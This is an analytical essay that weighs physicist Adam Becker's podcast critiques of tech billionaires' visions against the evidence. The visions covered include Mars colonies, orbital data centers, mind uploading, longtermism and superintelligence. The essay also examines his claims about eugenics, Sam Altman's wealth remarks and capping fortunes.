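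A longtermist could answer that a backup has to be separate from the Earth, even if it is unpleasant to live in. A settlement on Mars might escape an engineered plague that reached every shelter on Earth. But it would help only if it could survive without Earth. Becker's second objection is that settlers on Mars can't fall back on hunting and gathering, so they would need an industrial economy to make air, medicine and computer chips. He told Duran that this takes at least half a billion to a billion people. He does not explain the figure in the interviews, and automation might lower it considerably. Even so, any country with a complete modern industry can draw on far more than a million people, counting those in its trading partners.

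Becker doesn't object to exploring space, and called robotic missions "one of the epics of humanity." In Toronto, he said he would like to ask people who want to move to Mars whether they would spend the seven months of polar darkness at the South Pole, which would be far easier than living on Mars. The Space Review, a publication for people interested in spaceflight, quotes his line that "Mars would make Antarctica look like Tahiti" in its review of the book and suggests it may be an understatement.

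### Data centers in orbit

The episode notes for Computer Says Maybe call data centers in space "literally impossible," but Becker was more careful. When Dunn used the word "impossible," he replied, "You could do it, but it would never be a good idea."

Supporters of data centers in space say that they would have constant sunlight for power and cold for cooling. Becker accepts that the right orbit can mostly avoid the Earth's shadow, but his main objection is to the cooling. Space is cold, but it is also a vacuum, which insulates in the same way as the vacuum between the walls of a thermos flask. With no air or water to carry heat away, a data center could only radiate it, which requires very large structures that are hard to launch and unfold. Radiation in space would also damage the computers, and any repair might require a spacewalk.

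These are real difficulties, but he went too far when he added that a data center in space "would overheat." The International Space Station gets rid of its heat through radiators. A radiator at 27°C emits a little over 400 watts per square meter from each side, so a one-gigawatt data center would need at least 1.2 square kilometers of radiators. They would add a great deal of mass and cost, but the solar panels would take up nearly three times as much area.

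Engineers have begun to test the other objections. In November 2025, Google described Project Suncatcher, a design for satellites that carry its AI chips. Its researchers fired protons at the chips and found that the memory, the most sensitive part, began to malfunction only at nearly three times the dose they expected over five years. They calculated that launching and running such a system could cost about as much as the energy for a data center on the ground if launch prices fell below $200 a kilogram, which they thought might happen by the mid-2030s. Launch prices were far higher at the time. Becker's "never" is therefore a forecast about prices, and it could hold for years and still prove wrong.

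### Minds without bodies

Some of Becker's subjects hope to avoid the body's limits by copying their minds into computers. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *More Everything Forever*, Kurzweil expects computers to recreate human consciousness by 2045.

Becker's practical objection is that a copy of a brain would need too much detail. He told Dunn that the brain has around 100 billion neurons, and that the number of connections between them is not hopelessly larger than the number of transistors in modern computers. But a transistor is either on or off, while a connection between neurons has many states and responds to many chemicals. He concluded that a faithful copy would have to model the brain molecule by molecule. The brain has something like a trillion trillion molecules, which he said no foreseeable computer, including a quantum computer, could handle.

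Becker is right about the size of the task if a copy of the brain has to include every molecule, but nobody knows how much detail a mind depends on. A weather model predicts storms without following each molecule of air, and a useful model of the brain might also leave a lot out. Becker also warned in Toronto against taking the comparison between brains and computers literally. People once compared the brain to a clock, then to a hydraulic system and later to a telephone network, each time choosing the most complicated machine they knew.

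His deeper objection is to treating the mind as something a body carries around. He told Duran, "We don't haunt our bodies. We are our bodies." According to the Harvard Gazette, he told his audience that it is wrong to think of bodies as "space suits" for the mind or the nervous system, because "they are what we are." He found "something very dualist and haunted" in the way his subjects talk about the mind, dualism being the view that mind and body are separate.

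Many people who believe in uploading would deny being dualists. They think the mind is a pattern of activity in the brain, and that a different physical system could produce the same pattern. Becker told Dunn that they see themselves as software running on the brain's hardware. His remark about bodies rejects that view but doesn't refute it. Uploading also raises the question of whether a perfect copy would be the same person, since an original who survived the copying would still expect to die.

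### What happens to present problems

Becker objects to all these plans on moral grounds because they draw effort away from addressing climate change, inequality and the threat of nuclear war. He said on Computer Says Maybe that people who believe they are saving the species think any sacrifice is justified and every other problem is less important.

When the host in Toronto asked what we lose by chasing fantasies, Becker named the opportunity cost and said the projects also make existing problems worse. He blamed them for restarted coal plants, gas plants without permits and more concentrated wealth. He gave Takver the example of the gas plants powering a Tennessee data center for xAI, Musk's AI company. He also criticized Altman, the largest investor in the nuclear fusion company Helion, for answering a question about climate change by calling for easier permits for fusion plants. Helion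 promised a commercial plant by 2028, but Becker thought 40 years was more realistic and said such promises serve as an excuse for burning fossil fuels in the meantime. He said anyone with the technology to make Mars habitable could much more easily repair the Earth's climate.

The gas plants are his best evidence, because they are already producing emissions. The opportunity cost is harder to show, and he offers no evidence that the money would have gone to the climate or the poor if the billionaires had not dreamed about space.

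The charge fits effective altruists less well than it fits Musk. Del Río Rodríguez, who says he is neither a longtermist nor a utilitarian, complains that the book passes quickly over their spending on malaria nets and direct cash payments to poor people. He adds that MacAskill and Ord give away as much as 50% and 30% of their incomes, respectively. GiveWell, one of the movement's early institutions, looks for the charities that help people most per dollar. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky discussed charitable giving in *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (The New York Times, 2021). Longtermists don't ignore nuclear war either. A statement that MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom signed in 2023 asked governments to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

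The dispute over climate change is sharper. Ord put the existential risk from it at about 0.1% over a century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks combined. Becker writes that Ord and MacAskill are out of step with mainstream science on what extreme warming could do to civilization. Del Río Rodríguez checked the endnotes and found a philosopher's book review and an article by Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, who had contacted a number of researchers. He considers this weak evidence of mainstream opinion. Another participant in the discussion reported speaking to people involved with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, who thought the world economy would probably shrink involuntarily in the medium term if governments did not cut emissions soon.

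The commenter who had defended space settlements also thought longtermists were wrong to rank extinction so far above other disasters. A civilization that collapsed after using up its easily reached fossil fuels might never fully recover. The commenter guessed that such a collapse could be at least a tenth as bad as extinction, and thought it defensible to claim that extreme climate change is ten times as likely as an AI killing everyone. On those numbers, a longtermist should worry about the climate at least as much as about AI.

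## What he says drives the believers, and how hosts responded

Becker also told Hendrix why he thinks powerful people find these ideas attractive. Many of the world's problems persist, he said, because what is good for humanity often conflicts with the short-term interests of the powerful. He said the technology billionaires have found a philosophy without that conflict. If rockets and AI will save the world, the owner of a rocket or AI company helps everyone by getting richer. Becker said Musk talks about saving the world while "lining his own pockets."

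### What the beliefs offer

Becker told Hendrix that, besides profit, the ideas give believers a sense of meaning, "moral absolution" and a promise of escape from every limit. People who expect AI to carry humanity to an interstellar paradise can treat laws and ethical rules as mere delays. They can also hope to overcome the limits of biology and physics, and eventually death.

Becker thinks the billionaires are also driven by fear and never feel safe, however much they control. He retold a story about the novelists Kurt Vonnegut and Joseph Heller at a very rich man's party, where Heller said he had something their host would never have, which was "enough." Becker introduced this explanation as "irresponsible psychoanalyzing."

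In *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, Riley invited Becker to play psychoanalyst to Silicon Valley, and Becker said he was already doing so and would probably get in trouble for it. He recalled that most subjects came easily to him at school, but French was hard, and he decided that it mattered less because he was worse at it. He suspects that many people in technology dismiss the humanities for the same reason, since those subjects rarely satisfy a need for certainty. Riley said the same people seem comfortable with uncertainty once it has an invented percentage attached.

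Becker replied that most people dislike ambiguity, and that believing you have special access to the truth is comforting, even when that truth is an approaching apocalypse. He said that Yudkowsky has a clear sense of mission, and that he has one himself. The political crisis in the United States scares Becker, but his work against it keeps him from feeling "directionless."

That admission weakens the explanation. If both the hope of paradise and the expectation of doom comfort people, almost any strong belief about the future would fit. A sense of mission doesn't distinguish Yudkowsky from Becker either. The financial motive fits Musk and Altman much better than Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop companies from building their most valuable product.

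Becker's claims about what the founders say in public are better supported than his guesses about what their beliefs do for them emotionally. On Radical Candor's *AI Gods, Space Empires, and the Stories Tech Uses to Justify Power*, he said belief in this future is why OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Musk's brain implant company, Neuralink, exist. Musk has always said that he founded SpaceX to get people to Mars, and OpenAI's charter commits the company to building AGI for everyone's benefit.

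### Salvation in the language of science

Becker calls the ideology "technological salvation," and Riley asked why he uses religious terms for people who constantly talk about science. Becker said they dress up their ideas as science because they see, correctly, that people treat science as the authority on what is real. He thinks this misunderstands science, which he described as a complicated social process of testing ideas and reaching agreement. He called it "a religious impulse" to use science as a stamp that makes a claim valid.

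Becker told Hendrix that the believers' ideas descend partly from Christian millenarian thought of the late 19th and early 20th centuries, "filtered through bad readings of science fiction." Millenarians expected a sudden transformation of the world. Becker grew up in a secular Jewish family and has always seen Christianity from outside, so he asked Christian friends what certain words and concepts meant to them. Late in the writing he found *God Human Animal Machine*, by Megan O'Gieblyn, who had the religious training he lacked and had already traced many of the connections.

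Others have pushed the comparison further. A StarTalk host likened the industry's promises to the business model of a television evangelist, who tells viewers that their problems have a solution and then asks for money. Karpf jokes that rationalism is to Silicon Valley as Scientology is to Hollywood. He says Becker doesn't find this funny, because Becker thinks it is true.

The resemblance to religion is real, but similar resemblances are easy to find elsewhere. In a 2003 speech in San Francisco, the novelist Michael Crichton called environmentalism a religion, with its own Eden, fall from grace and day of judgment. Becker would rightly answer that measurements settle that dispute, so evidence also has to settle his dispute with the believers in superintelligence.

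### Eugenics and the willing slave

Becker's harshest charge is that the ideology belongs to a "racist eugenicist project." Eugenics was the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children. He told Hendrix that the concept of general intelligence has a long and racist history. According to the summary on Keen On America, he also sees eugenicist ideas in the way Musk and Andreessen talk about intelligence and population.

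Much of the ancestry is easy to document. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, also pioneered the measurement of mental ability. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. In 2023 Bostrom apologized for a 1990s email in which he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

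These facts show a line of descent and some ugly opinions, but not that people who work on AI or worry about it today want to control who has children. Most of them would reject the idea. Becker often moves from the first claim to the second without explaining the connection.

Becker's favorite example is Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer who popularized the idea of the singularity. Becker told Riley that Vinge had called Isaac Asimov's dream of willing slaves "a beautiful one," and said those were Vinge's exact words. The wording was slightly different in Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity, where he wrote that "the Asimov dream is a wonderful one" and asked readers to imagine a willing slave with a thousand times their abilities.

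Vinge used the adjective while discussing whether people could build rules into a superhuman machine, like the rules that stop Asimov's fictional robots from harming anyone. He found the hope attractive but expected it to fail. He thought strict rules would make a machine less capable, so competition would favor the more dangerous machines without them. Vinge is similarly uneasy in *Technological Singularity*, another version of the essay, where he describes science fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" and could no longer imagine what lay behind it.

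Still, the phrase raises a good question, which Becker put to Riley. AI executives talk about filling a data center with minds like Einstein's, which would work around the clock and need only electricity. Becker asked why such minds would work for the data center's owners. If the owners could make them work by threatening to switch them off, he said, the minds would be slaves. Riley called this eugenics in a digital realm, but slavery is the more accurate comparison. The question also raises a moral objection that doesn't depend on Becker's view that nobody is about to build such minds.

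### Believers or cynics?

Riley asked whether these people truly believe what they say, and Becker said most of them do. He thinks Yudkowsky argues in good faith. He called Kurzweil deluded, perhaps tragically so, but "not lying." For the billionaires, he said, it depends. Bezos has called for space colonies since high school, which suggests that he believes at least part of it. On StarTalk, Becker said that some executives are very cynical and make these promises to raise money, while others are sincere. He also told the hosts that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives its staff no retirement plans because it thinks the end is near.

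He told Riley that even if every billionaire were "a liar and a huckster," somebody would still have to explain why the ideas are wrong, because neither Bezos nor Altman invented the future they describe. People accept it because they have long expected the future to contain robots and rockets.

This is hard to reconcile with how others present the book. The publisher's description says that the billionaires' obsessions "are about oligarchic power, not preparing for the future." The episode notes for Swisher's interview, *Science vs. Silicon Valley with Adam Becker*, call the fantasies "a convenient cover for a racist, authoritarian power grab." A cover normally hides someone's real intention, and people who sincerely expect to save humanity would have no need to hide theirs.

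The two accounts are compatible if people come to believe what suits them. Riley proposed a version of this, borrowing from the historian Ibram X. Kendi, who argues that racist ideas developed to defend an economic system that already benefited white people. Riley suggested that billionaires similarly get rich first and then find ideas that justify their position. Becker agreed that powerful people have told such stories since at least the divine right of kings.

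But Becker's best evidence of sincerity counts against the idea that the wealth came before the belief. If Bezos wanted space colonies as a teenager, he didn't adopt the idea to defend a fortune he hadn't made yet. His wealth may have made him more confident, and it certainly gave him the means to build rockets. Becker needs only the more modest claim that sincere people can do great damage when nobody can refuse them.

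### Does Altman want all the money?

Becker told Hendrix that Altman wants OpenAI to gather "literally all of the wealth in the world," or close to it, and that Altman has said so himself. Becker cited a New York Times interview and was surprised that it had not received more attention.

The article is Cade Metz's March 2023 profile of Altman. Picciano's *CEO of OpenAI (ChatGPT) Sam Altman Interview* reprints a passage saying that in 2019 Altman expected AGI to bring unprecedented prosperity. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman says he plans to steal all the world’s wealth* reports that, in Metz's summary of Altman's idea, OpenAI would "capture much of the world's wealth." In the same sentence, Metz wrote that OpenAI would then redistribute the wealth to the people. Altman mentioned possible sums of $100 billion, $1 trillion and $100 trillion. The largest was less than a quarter of the world's household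 wealth at the time.

Becker turned "much" into "nearly all" and left out the redistribution, which changes what Altman was proposing. Altman had also discussed sharing the gains in 2021, when the journalist Ezra Klein questioned him about it in an interview reposted as *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*. He proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year and paying the proceeds to every adult citizen. In an essay published shortly before Becker's interview, Altman wrote that technology does not guarantee equality. Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI’s benefits may not be widely* reports that he suggested giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget," a personal share of AI computing power.

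Becker's complaint would still be serious if he put it more fairly. Altman admitted to Metz he did not know how OpenAI would hand out the money. Under the plan in the profile, a private company would first own the wealth and then decide who gets it, whereas voters can change a tax. Klein made a similar point when he said AI would redistribute power as well as wealth and jobs.

The profile also contains a remark that suits Becker's argument better than the one he chose. In Fortune, Robison (2023) quotes what Altman's mentor, Paul Graham, told the Times about why Altman would work on something that wouldn't make him richer. Graham said one possible answer was that Altman already had enough money, and "the other is that he likes power."

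### Yarvin, Musk and the billionaires

Becker told Hendrix that the movement's politics are both libertarian and authoritarian. He said its believers want to dismantle government and replace democracy with a single leader. That leader would eventually be an AI, but until then the heads of technology companies would fill the role. He used this to explain Musk's cuts to federal agencies, saying that people who think AI can do the government's work don't worry about what happens once the staff are gone.

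Becker called Vance a "disciple" of Yarvin and said the whole group wants kings. Vance did mention Yarvin by name in a 2021 podcast interview, while arguing that Trump should fire mid-level civil servants and replace them with "our people," but Becker's description goes beyond what Vance has said. Musk's cuts also have a simpler explanation, since many American conservatives who don't expect a singularity have wanted a smaller government for decades.

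Becker was similarly quick to conclude that the Trump administration had asked ChatGPT to set its tariff rates. When people asked chatbots for an easy way to calculate tariffs, several suggested dividing a country's trade surplus with the United States by its exports there, and the administration's formula was effectively much the same. The similarity is some evidence for Becker's conclusion, but officials could have thought of such a simple ratio themselves.

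Becker's remedy is to eliminate billionaires by making it impossible for anyone to have that much money. He told Hendrix that fortunes like Musk's come mainly from luck and weak regulation, and in Musk's case also from government contracts and carbon credits. Hendrix quoted the book's description of eliminating billionaires as "an investment in the political stability that makes prosperity possible." Becker added that the rich should want this too, since revolutions of every kind tend to be bad for them. On Radical Candor, he compared great wealth to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which poisons whoever holds it.

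Economists would raise an objection that his hosts did not. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create, so a wealth cap could cost the public more than it recovered if it discouraged even a few important companies. This doesn't address Becker's strongest reason for a cap, which is about power. It can be dangerous for one person to control a rocket company, a social network and an AI company, even if everyone gains from the products.

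### What the hosts asked

The StarTalk hosts came closest to testing him. When Becker was explaining why the billionaires want to leave Earth, one host interrupted to say that the billionaires had refused to be interviewed, "so you don't really know what's on their mind." Someone at the table answered that readers might be able to infer it from their writings. Becker added that they had given interviews to people who were nicer to them. He then gave his mixed answer about cynics and believers, and suggested that some see space as a fresh start because problems on Earth are messy. He thinks they are wrong, because people would take politics with them.

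The interruption was fair, because Becker can show from public statements what Musk says he wants, but not why he wants it. He did speak to several of the thinkers behind the ideas, including Yudkowsky, Ord and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, so his account of their motives is better supported than his account of the executives'.

Later, one host said that it is bad for any society when a very few people accumulate the wealth, and another asked him, "When did you become Marxist?" The first host denied being a Marxist but said nobody should have more than $2 billion. Becker said his book also ends by calling for a limit on wealth. A host suggested that he really meant a limit on the power of people with money. Becker agreed, but before he could say more, someone else argued that the two can't be separated, because enough money gives a person influence over every part of government.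 Becker was delighted and told the speaker, "You should follow me around." The host who wanted the cap also said that earning a billion dollars at $500 an hour, day and night, would take about 2,300 years, but the correct figure is about 230.

The discussion turned to the 90% tax rates of Franklin Roosevelt's time, but nobody mentioned that those were taxes on income. Most of a billionaire's fortune is shares that have risen in value, and an income tax doesn't apply to that gain until the owner sells them, so a cap on wealth like Becker's would need a different kind of tax.

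Riley mainly disagreed with Becker about how to classify "techno-fascism," which Riley suggested was something new. The writer Umberto Eco's list of 14 features of fascism begins with a cult of tradition and a rejection of modernism, and Riley thought Silicon Valley had reversed those two because it fantasizes about the future. Becker concluded that "it's just fascism." He argued that the people in his book do reject modernity, because they want to replace the scientific establishment's way of testing claims, and that they have invented a religion that harks back to older ones.

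Eco's essay supports Becker on the narrow point, because Eco noted that Fascists and Nazis also worshipped technology. The Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti glorified machines and speed before he joined Mussolini's movement, and Andreessen named him among the "patron saints" of his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. But disregard for scientific experts is a weak reason to call people fascists. It may help describe Yarvin's admirers, but it doesn't fit Ord or MacAskill, whom Becker treats as part of the same ideology.

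Hendrix mostly agreed with his guest and compared Schmidt's plan to burn more energy on the way to AGI to a "suicide pact with the machines." He asked whether China's vision of the future is just Silicon Valley's with the government in charge, and Becker said he didn't know enough to say. When asked what gave him hope, Becker named union organizing at technology companies, where he said workers believe these ideas far less than their bosses do. He suspects that executives want AI partly so they can stop depending on those workers. He also mentioned Democrats who had begun to fight back, Europe's handling of the industry, and the fact that he could publish his book without being arrested.

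Other hosts were openly on his side. Kim Scott, a former Google executive who co-hosts Radical Candor, told him that Silicon Valley had caught an "idea virus" and that his book was the inoculation. Danaylov, writing as Socrates, called the futures Becker criticizes "billionaire fever dreams." The writer Conner Habib, who hosts Against Everyone, reported in *Tech culture is anti-science* (2025) that he and Becker had "amped each other up a bit." Swisher was the warmest, calling Becker her "soulmate." Keen teased him by suggesting that the book should have been called *Less Nothing Never*.

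None of the hosts of Tech Policy Press, StarTalk, Radical Candor or Riley's newsletter defended longtermism or the case for AI doom as their own view, and none brought on a longtermist or an AI safety researcher to argue with Becker. The closest thing to a debate is a pair of written responses, Wood's to the Singularity.FM interview and Del Río Rodríguez's to *More Everything Forever* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

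### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Del Río Rodríguez objects to what he calls the book's "psychologizing." He says the chapter on effective altruism ends by saying that the movement's members are driven by a fear of death, though he found it slightly less personal than the chapter on the rationalists. A host who shared his views could have told Becker that people who fear death may still be right about what is likely to kill them.

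The same reply applies to the history. Galton also developed the idea of correlation, and two later eugenicists, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, built much of modern statistics. People don't reject these methods because of their inventors' motives, and cosmologists, including Becker, use them every day.

Becker can answer that he argues against the ideas first and explains their appeal afterwards. That is largely true of his arguments from physics, since the problems of living on Mars don't depend on Musk's character. It is less true of superintelligence, where his direct arguments are weaker and listeners may rely on his account of the believers' motives instead.

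Motives matter when the public has to take someone's word. Outsiders can't inspect an AI company's unreleased models or know what its chief executive will do with a trillion dollars. If he profits when people believe him, they have good reason to ask for independent evidence and legal limits before relying on his promises. That holds whether the company says its product will save the world or is too dangerous for anyone else to build.
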